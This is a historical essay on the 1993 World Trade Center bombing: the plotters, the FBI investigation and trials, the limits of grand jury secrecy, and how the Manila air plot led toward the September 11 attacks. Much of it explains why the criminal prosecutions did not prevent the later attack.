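# The 1993 World Trade Center bombing and why it did not prevent the September 11 attacks

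## The 1993 bombing and its links to September 11

On 26 February 1993 a small group of Islamist militants set off a van bomb in the garage beneath the World Trade Center in New York. Six people died and more than a thousand were injured, but the twin towers remained standing. The FBI arrested its first suspect within a week, and federal juries eventually convicted six men for the bombing. On 11 September 2001 hijackers flew two airliners into the same towers and brought both down. The principal architect of the second attack, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed (KSM), was the uncle of the man who had led the first.

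The 9/11 Commission (2004), the bipartisan commission that investigated the September 11 attacks, gives the fullest account of the years between 1993 and 2001. Most of the detail on the 1993 bombing comes from court judgments and prosecutors' testimony.

### The explosion

Ramzi Yousef, the leader of the plot, and his friend Eyad Ismoil left the van in the car park on the second basement level and escaped. The bomb went off at 12:18 p.m. According to *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, the blast opened a hole seven storeys high, and an FBI agent at the scene called the low number of deaths a miracle.

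Two of the prosecutors, Childers and DePippo (1998), later told a Senate subcommittee that the explosion threw a steel beam of about 3,000 pounds thirty feet into a room in Tower One, where four people died. The explosion almost toppled the hotel directly above. Two million gallons of water poured from broken pipes into the basements, and the complex lost its lighting, its heat and any means of communicating with the tenants. Childers and DePippo put the property damage at about $300 million. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, put it at more than $500 million in *United States v. Yousef* (2003).

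After his arrest, Yousef told investigators that he had meant one tower to fall onto the other, bringing both down, and that he had hoped to kill 250,000 people. That figure is strong evidence of his intent but a poor guide to what the plan could have done. Childers and DePippo estimated that about 20,000 people worked in the complex and another 80,000 passed through it on a given day.

In general terms, the towers stood because the bomb was too weak to bring them down. The plotters' own explanations matter more for what came later than the engineering does. On a computer disk from one plotter's office, investigators recovered an erased draft of a letter, apparently never sent. In it the group admitted that its "calculations were not very accurate this time", promised to be more precise in future, and warned that it would go on targeting the World Trade Center if the United States did not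 meet its demands. According to the 9/11 Memorial's *February 7, 1995*, an FBI agent flying Yousef past the towers by helicopter after his capture reminded him that they were still standing, and Yousef answered that they would not be if he had had enough money.

So the people responsible blamed the failure on miscalculation or a lack of money, either of which could improve. Nothing in the man's remarks or the letter suggested that they considered the target a mistake.

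The group also sent a letter to the *New York Times* under the name "Liberation Army, Fifth Battalion". They described the bombing as retaliation for American support of Israel and demanded that the United States end all aid to and diplomatic relations with Israel. They threatened further "missions" against military and civilian targets and claimed to have more than 150 soldiers ready for suicide attacks. Investigators identified seven bombers, and the claim about numbers was probably bluster. Anyone reading the letter in the spring of 1993 had reasonable grounds to think the same of the rest.

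### The people

Yousef grew up in Kuwait in a family from Baluchistan, the region on both sides of the border between Iran and Pakistan, trained with explosives in Afghanistan, and came to New York in September 1992 to carry out the attack. The judges in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Salameh* (1998) set out what the others did:

- Ahmad Ajaj, who had been living in Houston, plotted with Yousef in Pakistan and flew to New York with him, carrying bomb manuals and false papers; immigration inspectors found them at the airport, and he followed the preparations by telephone from jail.
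- Mohammed Salameh rented the van and a storage shed, and the FBI arrested him when he went back to the rental office for his deposit.
- Nidal Ayyad, an engineer at a New Jersey chemical company, used his job to order supplies and wrote the letter to the *Times*.
- Mahmoud Abouhalima, a hired-car driver, helped find the apartment where the group worked and helped prepare the bomb there.

Abdul Rahman Yasin, who also worked in the apartment, fled the country, and the FBI still listed him as at large fifteen years later. Ismoil joined last, arriving from Dallas four days before the explosion.

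Omar Abdel Rahman, the "Blind Sheikh", was less directly involved. He was an Egyptian cleric who had moved to the United States in 1990 and preached at a Brooklyn mosque that several of the bombers attended. He taught that Muslims had a religious duty to fight God's enemies and that America was the foremost oppressor. Prosecutors charged him with seditious conspiracy rather than with planting the bomb. In *United States v. Rahman*, they alleged a wider plan for a campaign of urban terrorism, which included helping the Trade Center bombers.

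The other was KSM. He earned a degree in mechanical engineering in North Carolina in 1986, then went to Afghanistan for the war against the Soviets, and by 1992 was a project engineer at the Qatari ministry of electricity and water. The 9/11 Commission's *Al Qaeda Aims at the American Homeland* (2004) reports that he and Yousef often spoke by telephone that autumn about progress and funds. On 3 November 1992 he wired $660 to Salameh's bank account. The Commission found no more substantial contribution and called his part in the bombing a cameo. An investigator ranking these men by their known roles in the 1993 bombing would have put the future organiser of September 11 near the bottom.

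### The agencies

Four parts of the American government matter most in what came next, and each had a different job.

The FBI investigates federal crimes, and in 1986 it gained authority to investigate terrorist attacks on Americans abroad. It also had a long and sometimes abusive history of gathering intelligence at home. It did most of its work through 56 field offices, each largely free to set its own priorities. A single office took charge of each investigation, and the New York office led the one into the bombing.

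Federal prosecutors in the Manhattan office of the United States Attorney for the Southern District of New York used the FBI's findings to try to prove to a jury that particular people were guilty of particular crimes.

The CIA collects and analyses intelligence from all sources, mainly for the president, and carries out covert operations abroad. Its Counterterrorist Center, which included staff on loan from the FBI, gathered and analysed intelligence on international terrorism. After the explosion, the Center searched its files and questioned its sources around the world for leads on the culprits.

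The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote the security rules that airlines and airports had to follow. Congress had also told it to promote the aviation industry, which sometimes conflicted with its security role. Its forty-person intelligence unit relied on the FBI, the CIA and other agencies for information about threats. The bombing of an underground garage was outside the FAA's responsibilities, but the agency became relevant because Yousef and his uncle next targeted aircraft.

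Other bodies, including the Immigration and Naturalization Service, had smaller parts. The Service had stopped both Ajaj and Yousef at Kennedy Airport. It detained Ajaj, who had the manuals, and released Yousef to await an asylum hearing. Each had said he was travelling alone.

### From 1992 to 2001

The dates below come from the two Second Circuit judgments, the prosecutors' testimony and the Commission's report.

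| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1992 | Ajaj leaves Houston for a training camp on the Afghan–Pakistani border; he and Yousef begin to plot attacks in the United States |
| 1 September 1992 | Ajaj and Yousef land in New York |
| 3 November 1992 | KSM wires $660 to Salameh |
| 26 February 1993 | The bomb explodes; Yousef flies to Pakistan the same night |
| 4 March 1993 | The FBI arrests Salameh |
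| June 1993 | The FBI arrests Abdel Rahman and others over a plan to bomb New York landmarks |
| March 1994 | A jury convicts Salameh, Ayyad, Abouhalima and Ajaj |
| January 1995 | Police in Manila uncover a plan by Yousef and KSM to bomb a dozen American airliners |
| 7 February 1995 | Pakistani and American officers capture Yousef in Islamabad |
| January 1996 | American prosecutors obtain an indictment of KSM over the Manila plot; he leaves Qatar for Afghanistan |
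| May 1996 | Osama bin Laden, expecting to lose his refuge in Sudan, moves to Afghanistan |
| Mid-1996 | KSM proposes to Bin Laden an attack by trained pilots who would crash aircraft into buildings |
| November 1997 | A jury convicts Yousef and Ismoil of the 1993 bombing |
| 23 February 1998 | Bin Laden publishes a religious ruling calling for attacks on Americans |
| 7 August 1998 | Al Qaeda bombs the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people |
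| Spring 1999 | Bin Laden tells KSM that al Qaeda will back his proposal, which its members call the "planes operation" |
| 15 January 2000 | The first two future hijackers arrive in Los Angeles |
| 12 October 2000 | Al Qaeda attacks the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen, its second attempt on an American warship that year |
| 11 September 2001 | Hijackers seize four airliners and destroy the World Trade Center; nearly 3,000 people die |

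### Was it al Qaeda the first time?

The evidence that a single organisation failed in 1993 and succeeded in 2001 is weaker than these dates make it seem.

Bin Laden founded al Qaeda in Afghanistan in 1988, and there is no serious doubt that it carried out the September 11 attacks. The 9/11 Commission was much more cautious about linking him to the 1993 bombing. It called his involvement "at best cloudy", and said the same of the New York landmarks plot and the Manila plot. It described Yousef and Khalid Sheikh Mohammed as rootless but experienced operatives who were not necessarily members of any organisation, but who travelled the world and joined projects with some link to Bin Laden, Abdel Rahman or their associates. The Commission thought it would be misleading to refer too often to "al Qaeda operations" in these early years, but also misleading to ignore the connections.

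The 1993 bombers had many connections to al Qaeda. The Brooklyn mosque housed the largest American branch of al Khifa, which recruited Muslims for the Afghan war and had begun as an outpost of an organisation Bin Laden helped to run. Ali Mohamed, a former Egyptian officer who had enlisted in the US Army and become an instructor at Fort Bragg, trained extremists at the mosque, and some of his pupils were later convicted for the 1993 bombing. By December 1993 he was leading an al Qaeda team in Nairobi, scouting targets for what became the embassy bombings. Bin Laden also admired Abdel Rahman. These connections show that the bombers and al Qaeda had teachers and meeting places in common, but not that Bin Laden ordered the bombing, paid for it or knew about it in advance.

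KSM told interrogators that Yousef never belonged to al Qaeda and never met Bin Laden. He said that he himself met Bin Laden in 1996 for the first time since 1989 and turned down an invitation to join, and that even after joining in late 1998 or 1999 he refused to swear the oath of loyalty. These claims should be treated with caution, because the Commission could not question KSM or his interrogators, and it noted that he liked to present himself as an independent entrepreneur who needed backers. Still, nobody has produced a document or witness placing Yousef in al Qaeda in 1993.

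Some writers are less cautious. A former agent of the State Department's Diplomatic Security Service, writing for the security-analysis firm RANE (2015), attributes the bombing outright to al Qaeda, and says the same group had attacked American targets in Yemen two months earlier. The agent investigated the Yemen attacks in person, which gives the claim some weight. But the Commission tied even the Yemen hotel bombings to al Qaeda only indirectly, through a local group whose leader sat on a council of Bin Laden's allies. The FBI's short official history, *First Strike* (2008), calls the 1993 attack "something of a deadly dress rehearsal" for September 11 and says al Qaeda would "return". The comparison is reasonable with hindsight, but "return" assumes that al Qaeda was involved in 1993, which is in doubt. In the mid-1990s, The National Interest's *The World Trade Center Bomb* even advanced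 the theory that Yousef was an agent of Iraq.

The uncertainty was greater in 1993. The 9/11 Commission found that until 1996 hardly anyone in the American government understood that Bin Laden inspired and organised this kind of terrorism. An official who asked in 1993 which organisation was behind the bombing would have had trouble getting a useful answer, and might well have concluded that nobody was involved beyond the men in custody.

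A loose circle of people persisted from 1993 to 2001, and some of them shared the aim of punishing the United States for its Middle East policy by killing very large numbers of Americans at symbols of the country's wealth and power. KSM gave his interrogators much the same grievance, American support for Israel, that Ayyad had put in his letter to the *Times*. When KSM, Bin Laden and al Qaeda's military chief drew up a list of targets in 1999, Bin Laden wanted the White House and the Pentagon. By KSM's account, he himself wanted the World Trade Center. If that is right, a relative of Yousef's revived the old target, and al Qaeda supplied the money and the men.

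An aim like this, which survives a failed attempt and leads to another by the same people or others who share it, can be called persistent intent. It can continue after the original culprits are imprisoned. On 11 September 2001, Yousef was serving life plus 240 years in an American prison, and Salameh, Ayyad, Abouhalima and Ajaj were also imprisoned in the United States.

The 1993 bombers had said explicitly what they wanted to destroy. They failed, and the authorities caught nearly all of them, but some people who shared their aim were still at large. Nobody could fairly have expected an official in 1993 to predict the flights or the date of the September 11 attacks, but why did the bombing not lead to defences against them?

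## How the bombing was handled as a criminal case

After the explosion, President Clinton told the National Security Council to coordinate the government's response, but the FBI's New York office ran the investigation, which aimed to find the bombers and put them on trial. It did this very well, and most of the debate since has been about what the criminal case did not address.

### From a piece of the van to the arrests

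On 28 February 1993, two days after the bombing, investigators in the wrecked garage found pieces of a van that had blown apart from the inside. According to the 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *1993 World Trade Center Bombing Investigation*, two of the pieces had an identification number on them, which the FBI traced to a rental agency in Jersey City. The agency had rented the van to Mohammed Salameh.

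*Foreign Terrorists in America* (Childers and DePippo, 1998) reports that Salameh prepared a cover story by telling the police, the night before the bombing, that someone had stolen the van. He gave them the wrong licence number, so they could not register the theft. On the afternoon of the explosion he went to the rental office and asked for his $400 deposit, but the staff told him to come back with a police report. He bought a ticket to Amsterdam on 1 March. On 4 March, the day before he planned to leave the country, he returned to the office, where FBI agents were waiting for him.

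The judges of the Second Circuit later called Salameh's attempt to get back his deposit on the rented van a "ludicrous mistake", and it became the best-known fact about the case. It was a little less foolish than it sounds, because a man whose rented van really had been stolen would also ask for his deposit back. Salameh was confident that the explosion had blown the van to pieces, but he wrongly assumed that nobody could identify them.

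The other arrests followed quickly. A telephone number that Salameh had given the rental agency led agents to an apartment. A storage company employee told the FBI about a shed, and agents searched it on 5 March and found chemicals for making explosives. They arrested Nidal Ayyad on 10 March and matched his DNA to saliva on the envelope of the letter to the *New York Times*. Mahmoud Abouhalima had flown to Sudan, but Egyptian authorities caught him and handed him over about three weeks later. Agents interviewed Abdul Rahman Yasin and released him for lack of evidence, and he left for Jordan.

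Ahmad Ajaj finished his sentence for passport fraud and left prison on 1 March, three days after the explosion, and immigration officers did not detain him again until 9 March. By then the government had held his bomb manuals for six months. The judge in the passport case had ordered prosecutors to return his belongings or explain why they would not. They did neither, and in December 1992 one of them served a grand jury subpoena for many of the papers. That prosecutor later explained that the FBI and the New York police were using them in a joint investigation of terrorism. So some investigators had recognised what the papers were by December, about two months before the bombing. Meanwhile, Ajaj was discussing with Yousef by telephone whether somebody could collect them.

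The bombers' circle had also been involved in an earlier criminal case. In 1990 El Sayyid Nosair, helped by Abouhalima, shot dead Rabbi Meir Kahane, the founder of the militant Jewish Defense League, in New York. Police took 47 boxes of notes and paramilitary manuals from Nosair's home. *Joint Inquiry Staff Statement* (Hill, 2002) comes from the House and Senate intelligence committees' investigation of the September 11 attacks, which preceded the 9/11 Commission. FBI officials told the inquiry's staff that the police and the district attorney resisted calling the murder a conspiracy because they wanted a quick end to a volatile case. Much of the material in the boxes was not translated for at least two years. The FBI officials were describing other people's mistakes, so they may have assigned blame unfairly, but the delay in translation is hard to excuse.

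The Kahane murder is an early example of a closed incident, which is one the authorities stop working on once they have punished the culprit or fixed the immediate fault. After that, nobody has the job of watching for a repeat.

### The plan against New York landmarks

The FBI had an informant with access to the bombers' circle, a former Egyptian army officer named Emad Salem, but stopped using him shortly before the bombing. According to Hill, nothing then indicated an attack of that size or an intention to kill thousands. The FBI took Salem back after the explosion, and he secretly recorded followers of Omar Abdel Rahman as they planned a "day of terror" in New York. *Protecting Our National Security from Terrorist Attacks* (Fitzgerald, 2003) lists the targets as the Holland and Lincoln tunnels, the George Washington Bridge, the United Nations and the FBI's building. The FBI arrested the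 plotters in June 1993, some of them while they were mixing explosives.

Within four months of the first attack, people from the same circle, with the same spiritual leader, were preparing another. The FBI caught them because it had an informant among them. This is the best evidence that police methods could stop a group that kept planning attacks, but the success depended heavily on that one informant, whom the Bureau had let go only months earlier.

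### Four trials

The government brought the bombing and the related plots to court in four trials.

| Jury's verdict | Convicted | Subject of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 1994 | Salameh, Ayyad, Abouhalima, Ajaj | The Trade Center bombing |
| 1 October 1995 | Abdel Rahman and nine others | Seditious conspiracy, including the landmarks plot |
| 5 September 1996 | Yousef and two others | The Manila air plot |
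| 12 November 1997 | Yousef, Ismoil | The Trade Center bombing |

The first trial began in September 1993, according to the Justice Department OIG's *World Trade Center Bombing*. Prosecutors called more than 200 witnesses and introduced over 1,000 exhibits. Judge Kevin Duffy sentenced each defendant to 240 years, basing the figure on the combined life expectancies of the six people killed. In August 1998 the Second Circuit upheld all the convictions but sent the sentences back to Duffy for reconsideration.

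Abdel Rahman's trial was the broadest. The judge, Mukasey (1995), told the jury in *United States v. Abdel Rahman* that the charge covered both the Trade Center bombing and the plans against the landmarks. *United States v. Rahman* lists the murder of Rabbi Kahane among the same group's acts. Nosair, whom a state jury had acquitted of that murder in 1991, was among those convicted.

On 8 January 1998, nearly five years after the explosion, Judge Duffy sentenced Yousef for both the Manila plot and the Trade Center bombing.

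### What the jury had to decide

A criminal trial decides whether particular people committed particular crimes. Judges exclude a lot of information, or tell jurors to disregard it, to keep the trial fair, but some of that information would be useful in judging the size of a threat.

Under the federal rules of evidence, a judge may exclude relevant material if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Judge Duffy reviewed the papers and tapes from Ajaj's luggage one by one and excluded a number of them. Those he admitted included Ajaj's handwritten notes, several manuals, a tract calling terrorism a religious duty, and a videotape in which a man destroys a building flying an American flag by driving a truck into it. The Second Circuit agreed that these helped to prove the conspiracy and the defendants' intent. Ajaj's and Yousef's fingerprints were on pages whose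 contents matched the bomb, and Abouhalima had copies of two of the same texts at home.

That was enough for a conviction. But Ajaj had also obtained a letter of introduction to Khaldan, the camp where he trained, with a request that its leader teach him about weapons and explosives. An intelligence analyst would want to know who wrote the letter, who paid for the camp, how many others had trained there and where they had gone, but prosecutors did not need the answers to convict Ajaj. In *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004), the 9/11 Commission's staff said that Yousef had trained in Afghan camps that Bin Laden funded, and that many al Qaeda operatives and members of other groups had passed through them.

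Salameh and Ayyad opened a joint bank account in October 1992, deposited about $8,500 and moved it a week later to an account in Salameh's name. Prosecutors could use these transactions to show that the two men were financing the bomb. The $660 that KSM wired to Salameh in November added almost nothing to the case against either man, although in hindsight KSM's name was the most important one in the bank records.

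Judge Duffy also told the jurors that the defendants' political beliefs were not on trial and that associating with conspirators did not make someone a conspirator. Even someone who knew all about the plot but did nothing was not a member of it, he said. These protections are sensible for people facing life in prison, but an analyst working on the same material would begin with the associations and the people who knew and kept quiet.

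Two of the six indicted men, Yousef and Yasin, were missing from the first trial. Yousef, the leader, was abroad. At the end of the trial, Salameh's lawyer argued that Yousef had planned everything and that Salameh was his unwitting dupe. Abouhalima would not even concede that a bomb had caused the explosion. The jurors therefore spent six months on how much the minor figures had known.

### Signs of a further attempt

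The investigation also produced direct evidence of persistent intent, though some of it is better than the rest.

The strongest piece of evidence is the unsent letter from Ayyad's office, which promised a more precise second attack. The 9/11 Memorial & Museum also says that an FBI specialist recovered a document from Ayyad's work computer that referred to the letter sent to the *Times*. The exact words of the threat come from Childers and DePippo, who tried the case and were describing their own evidence, so there is little reason to doubt them. The public threat is even easier to attribute to Ayyad, because he is linked to it by the DNA on the envelope and by his call to the *Daily News* the day after the bombing to claim responsibility, which the newspaper recorded.

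The evidence for Yousef's remark from the helicopter about lacking money is weaker. The ABA Journal's *Feb. 26, 1993* words it slightly differently from the museum, and introduces it as something he "is said to have remarked". Both accounts are later retellings, but they agree on the substance, which fits what Yousef told investigators about his aim. The remark was still a prisoner's boast, and it revealed no new plan.

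By February 1995 Ayyad and Yousef were both in custody, and an official who had read the letter and heard about the remark could reasonably have concluded that the danger had ended with their arrests. The papers from Ajaj's luggage were less dramatic but more useful, because they led to people nobody had arrested, including whoever had run the camp and vouched for him there. Others could still get the same training at the camp.

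### "Case solved, justice done"

The 9/11 Commission thought four features of the episode mattered for the story of September 11:

1. The bombing signalled a new kind of terrorist, whose "rage and malice had no limit".
2. The FBI and the Justice Department did excellent work. As an unfortunate result, people came to believe that the law enforcement system was well equipped to cope with terrorism.
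3. The successful use of the courts hid the need to examine the character and extent of the new threat, and the trials did not bring Bin Laden's network to the attention of policymakers or the public.
4. The bombing made people more aware of terrorism, but the convictions also led them to underestimate it.

The Commission argued that legal proceedings, by their nature, mark events as finished in the public's eyes, with the "case solved, justice done". Prosecutors had no duty to ask whether the bombing might be a sign of worse to come. They could not present all their evidence about people they had not charged, and the process gave nobody occasion to compare how terrorists in different cases had entered the country, raised money and operated once inside.

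Conspiracy law lets prosecutors present separate events as parts of one conspiracy. In Abdel Rahman's trial, they connected a 1990 murder, the 1993 bombing and a plot that was never carried out. But they did so to prove the guilt of ten defendants, and that purpose was served once the jury convicted them.

Fourth, the Commission wrote that government lawyers had stressed Yousef's technical skill, but the public image that lasted was of "stupid Salameh" going back for his deposit. The Commission cited no survey to support this, but officials did describe the group in similar terms. In a statement written nine years after the bombing, Hill still described the people behind it and the landmarks plot as highly motivated but not particularly skilled.

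Anyone who judged the threat by the men on trial was using a biased sample, because the police tend to catch the least careful members of a group first. Yousef was on a flight to Pakistan within hours of the explosion, while Salameh was still in New Jersey six days later. Al Qaeda later made a practice of moving members out before an attack. Nearly all of them had left East Africa by the night before the 1998 embassy bombings, except for the suicide squads and a few people who stayed to clean up. Several leaders of the attack on the USS *Cole* left Yemen in the days before it, and Hill notes that those who remained included relatively untrained and unskilled men.

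Investigators and intelligence specialists did not treat the 1993 bombing as a closed incident. The FBI put Yousef on its Most Wanted list in April 1993 and kept looking for him. It also followed up other suspects, which led to the indictment of KSM. Freeh, the FBI's director from 1993 to 2001, later maintained that the attack had "powerfully focused" the Bureau on prevention, and in his first budget request after the bombing he had indeed told Congress that merely solving such crimes was not enough. In July 1995 the intelligence agencies jointly warned of a "new breed" of terrorist who was loosely organised and had no state sponsor. According to Hill, however, neither the FBI nor the CIA assigned anyone to work only on these terrorists until January 1996, so for almost three years after the bombing nobody had the full-time job of working out what they might do next.

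### Grand jury secrecy and the CIA

James Woolsey, the director of the CIA from 1993 to January 1995, said in an October 2001 Frontline interview, *R. James Woolsey*, that his agency did not know what the bombing investigation was turning up. He said that Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure had kept the evidence "bottled up" inside law enforcement for at least a couple of years, until the trials took place.

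The rule concerns grand juries, panels of citizens who decide whether there is enough evidence to charge someone with a federal crime. Prosecutors also use them to investigate, since a grand jury can order people to testify or hand over documents. *The Consequences of Enlisting Federal Grand Juries in the War on Terrorism* (Beale and Felman, 2002) explains that grand jury proceedings have historically been secret. Before the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 relaxed the rule, prosecutors could disclose them only to people directly involved in enforcing federal criminal law, or by court order in sharply limited circumstances. In an April 2004 broadcast published by the think tank FDD (2004), Woolsey said it had been illegal for the FBI to give the CIA the terrorism material it had obtained by grand jury subpoena in New York.

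Prosecutors confirm that the rule caused trouble. Fitzgerald, who worked on the Bin Laden investigation in New York, told the Senate about Wadih el Hage, an al Qaeda member from the Nairobi cell whom prosecutors called before a grand jury in September 1997. El Hage lied repeatedly, but he also gave possible leads to the whereabouts of an associate and his files. The prosecutors believed that they could not pass these leads to the intelligence agencies, so they asked el Hage if he would tell an FBI agent outside the room what he had told the grand jury. He agreed, and the FBI lawfully shared the interview with the agencies. Fitzgerald complained that the country's safety had depended on a terrorist's consent.

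But the rule was narrower than Woolsey described. The 9/11 Commission found that it covered only the small fraction of information that prosecutors had presented to a grand jury, and that even then there were exceptions. FBI field offices, however, interpreted it so broadly that it could have applied to much of what they found in any investigation.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (1993), which advises the executive branch on the law, discussed some of the exceptions in an opinion of 21 September 1993. It concluded that a grave threat of terrorism might justify the attorney general in telling the president about grand jury matters. It also thought that the attorney general could share such material with the president and senior officials to get their help in enforcing the criminal law. The opinion (reproduced by the Medical and Public Health Law Site) gives the Trade Center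 grand jury as a plausible example. These exceptions were narrow, and they allowed disclosure to the White House rather than to the CIA's analysts. In a later opinion, the office believed that a court would allow disclosure to the intelligence agencies, but only if the president authorised it and there was a compelling need.

Much of the evidence was never covered by grand jury secrecy. Immigration inspectors took Ajaj's manuals at an airport months before any grand jury asked for them. Agents found the chemicals with a search warrant. Prosecutors began presenting their exhibits in open court in the autumn of 1993, seven months after the bombing. Woolsey ran the CIA for ten months after the first verdict, and nothing in Rule 6(e) prevented his staff from reading the trial record. The rule can explain why the agency had little information in the spring of 1993, but not why it still lacked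 so much in 1995.

Bob Kerrey, a former senator who sat on the 9/11 Commission, came to a similar conclusion about later cases. He told Fitzgerald at the June 2004 hearing that the 2001 embassy bombing trial gave a clearer picture of Bin Laden than the secret briefings policymakers had received. Fitzgerald replied that he had always been confused by why people ignored what became public. But he cautioned that prosecutors had spent three years working through wiretaps and documents before the trial, and that much of what was plain by then had been obscure when the FBI first collected it.

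Another of Woolsey's criticisms is better founded. He told Frontline that prosecutors were the wrong people to decide who was behind an attack, because anyone facing a jury learns that "simplicity is your friend, complexity is your enemy". Prosecutors concentrate on the defendants they have and a story that will convict them. This criticism is close to the Commission's view, and it would hold even if the FBI had been free to share all its information.

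### The theory of an Iraqi sponsor

Woolsey had Iraq in mind as the sponsor. Laurie Mylroie argued in *The National Interest* in the winter of 1995–96 that Iraq had organised the bombing and that the government had missed this by treating it as a crime committed by a few individuals. She later expanded the argument into a book, *Study of Revenge*.

Investigators believed that Yousef was Abdul Basit, a Pakistani who had grown up in Kuwait. Mylroie's main claim was that Abdul Basit was a real person whose identity an Iraqi intelligence agent had taken over after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Yousef had entered the United States on an Iraqi passport, and Yasin went to live in Iraq after the attack. In her view, the men the FBI caught were expendable. The Middle East Intelligence Bulletin (2001) published a version of the argument that June, claiming that Iraqi intelligence had directed the operation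 and left "a few minor figures" behind to take the blame. According to this argument, the early arrests helped hide the sponsor because they moved the evidence into a criminal case, where national security agencies could not see it.

The theory had serious supporters. James Fox, who headed the FBI's New York office at the time of the bombing, said in a comment publicised by Mylroie that most of the veteran investigators accepted it, though they could not be certain. Woolsey told Frontline that his best guess was Iraq but that he could not prove it. Within days of September 11, The New Republic's *Blood Baath* urged investigators to reopen the 1993 case and look for Iraqi involvement in both attacks.

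Investigators looked for a state sponsor and, Hill reports, expected to find one. One first suspected Serbia, and later the prevailing opinion was that Libya was responsible. Others thought Iraq might be taking revenge for the Gulf War, and Yousef's passport strengthened that suspicion. The investigators never found a state sponsor, and they gradually accepted that the attackers belonged to cells with no link to any country. Bergen, in *The War on Iraq She Wrote*, quotes Richard Clarke, the veteran White House counterterrorism official, who called the Iraqi theory "totally discredited" after years of investigation. In 2004 the Commission's staff reported no credible evidence that Iraq and al Qaeda had cooperated on attacks against the United States.

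Failing to find evidence of a sponsor does not prove there was none, and Woolsey was right that intelligence work cannot wait for the standard of proof used in court. But the theory became harder to believe as more came out about Yousef's family. KSM was his uncle and worked with him in Manila. An Iraqi impostor would have had to deceive or recruit KSM, which would be a second secret that no one has found evidence for.

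Mylroie had noticed a real weakness, since no jury in these cases had to decide whether anyone had sponsored the defendants. She then concluded that a government had, which was what most terrorism experts had learned to expect during the Cold War. Clarke says that Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defence, told him at a meeting some months before September 11 that he was giving Bin Laden too much credit, and that Bin Laden could not have carried out something like the 1993 attack without a state sponsor. If Clarke's account is accurate, the search for a state sponsor led a senior official to take the danger from Bin Laden less seriously.

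### What the prosecutions achieved

Besides the number of convictions, defenders of the criminal cases can point to the investigation of the landmarks plot, which prevented what could have been a much deadlier attack than the February bombing. That investigation also put Abdel Rahman in prison for life.

The cases also produced intelligence. A relative of Nosair's went to Saudi Arabia to raise money for his legal defence, and Bin Laden was one of the donors. The agent on the case told the Joint Inquiry that this was how the FBI's New York office first heard Bin Laden's name. Deborah Doran, an FBI agent who spent years on al Qaeda, told the Commission's hearing that KSM's name had also emerged from the New York investigations of the early 1990s. She said that before September 11, the New York office, the Manhattan prosecutors, and analysts at FBI headquarters and the CIA's Counterterrorist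 Center held most of what the government knew about al Qaeda.

Prosecutors, unlike intelligence officers, could also offer deals over charges and sentences. Jamal al Fadl, a defector from al Qaeda whom the CIA had brought in, became a cooperating witness for the FBI in December 1996. He and other informants identified Bin Laden as the head of the organisation and described its committees and training camps. Prosecutors set out that structure in a public indictment in the autumn of 1998. That September they had also arrested Ali Mohamed, the former army instructor who had trained some of the 1993 bombers, for lying to a grand jury. He later admitted that he had been about to rejoin Bin Laden in Afghanistan.

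Doran and Fitzgerald were defending their own work, but the names and dates are on record and make it hard to argue that the courts merely got in the way of intelligence. The timing supports their case less well, because most of this knowledge came after 1996 and from investigations of al Qaeda itself. The first Trade Center trial had produced the name of a camp and a set of manuals, but the Commission found that the trial did not lead the public or policymakers to Bin Laden.

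The other limit was that prosecutors needed the suspect in custody. During the 2008 presidential campaign, Barack Obama praised the handling of the 1993 bombing as a model of criminal justice. The American Spectator's *Ex-Clinton CIA Director Blasts Obama as Naive* reports that Woolsey replied that relying on law enforcement alone had been a "miserable failure", since grand juries had indicted both Bin Laden and KSM in the 1990s without stopping either of them. FBI agents had made much the same point to the Commission in their own defence. They said that they had no cruise missiles, that they could declare war only by indicting someone, and that they had taken the lead against terrorism because they had been asked to.

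When the jury convicted Salameh and the others in March 1994, Yousef had been a fugitive for a year. In January 1995, police in Manila discovered his plot to bomb American airliners over the Pacific.

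## The Manila air plot and how it led to the planes operation

Yousef planned the attacks on the airliners with his uncle KSM, whose only known contribution to the 1993 bombing had been $660. The bombing had failed by Yousef's own standard, but the 9/11 Commission found that the instant notoriety it brought him inspired KSM, who later planned the September 11 attacks, to start planning his own attacks on the United States.

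### Twelve airliners

In 1994 KSM went with Yousef to the Philippines and helped plan an attack for the first time. They shared an apartment in Manila that summer, bought bomb materials, and studied flights to Hong Kong and Seoul that continued to the United States. They planned to blow up twelve American jumbo jets over the Pacific within two days. The bombers would get off at a stopover, and the bombs would explode on the next leg. The twelve planes could have carried around 4,000 people, more than died on September 11.

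Many writers call the Manila air plot "Bojinka" and say the word is Serbo-Croatian for "big bang". According to the 9/11 Commission's *Notes*, KSM told interrogators that it was a nonsense word he had picked up at the front in Afghanistan.

The two men also planned to assassinate President Clinton during his November 1994 visit to Manila and to destroy cargo aircraft bound for the United States. The congressional Joint Inquiry also lists plans to kill the Pope and to bomb the American and Israeli embassies in Manila. Some of these plans were well advanced and others were only talk. Anyone who learned of them all at once had to decide which to take seriously, and the obvious test was whether the men had started to prepare.

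KSM left the Philippines in September 1994 and met Yousef in Karachi, where they recruited Wali Khan Amin Shah, whom KSM knew from Afghanistan. KSM then returned to his government job in Qatar. He later said that he and Shah's associates had funded the plot.

Yousef went back to Manila that autumn to test his bombs, and set one off in a cinema. In December he tested his plan by leaving another on Philippine Airlines Flight 434 and getting off at a stopover. It exploded on the way to Tokyo, killing a Japanese passenger, Haruki Ikegami, and badly damaging the aircraft, which the crew landed in Okinawa. The result gave Yousef reason to continue with the plan.

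In early January 1995, an accidental kitchen fire in the Manila apartment exposed the plot, according to Philstar's *Long before 9/11, FBI knew terrorists in RP were working to fly* (2006). Philippine police found the bomb workshop and arrested Abdul Hakim Murad, one of the plotters. They concluded that the same group had bombed Flight 434. Yousef escaped to Pakistan.

Yousef went ahead with the plan against cargo aircraft, although his uncle KSM says he told him by telephone to hide instead. On 7 February, about a month after the fire, officers captured Yousef in Islamabad after an accomplice turned him in. The evidence they gathered included materials for the cargo plan. Yousef had kept planning attacks after two failures, in New York and Manila, and stopped only when he was in custody. The Commission found no evidence for some press reports that KSM was in the same guesthouse at the time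 of the arrest.

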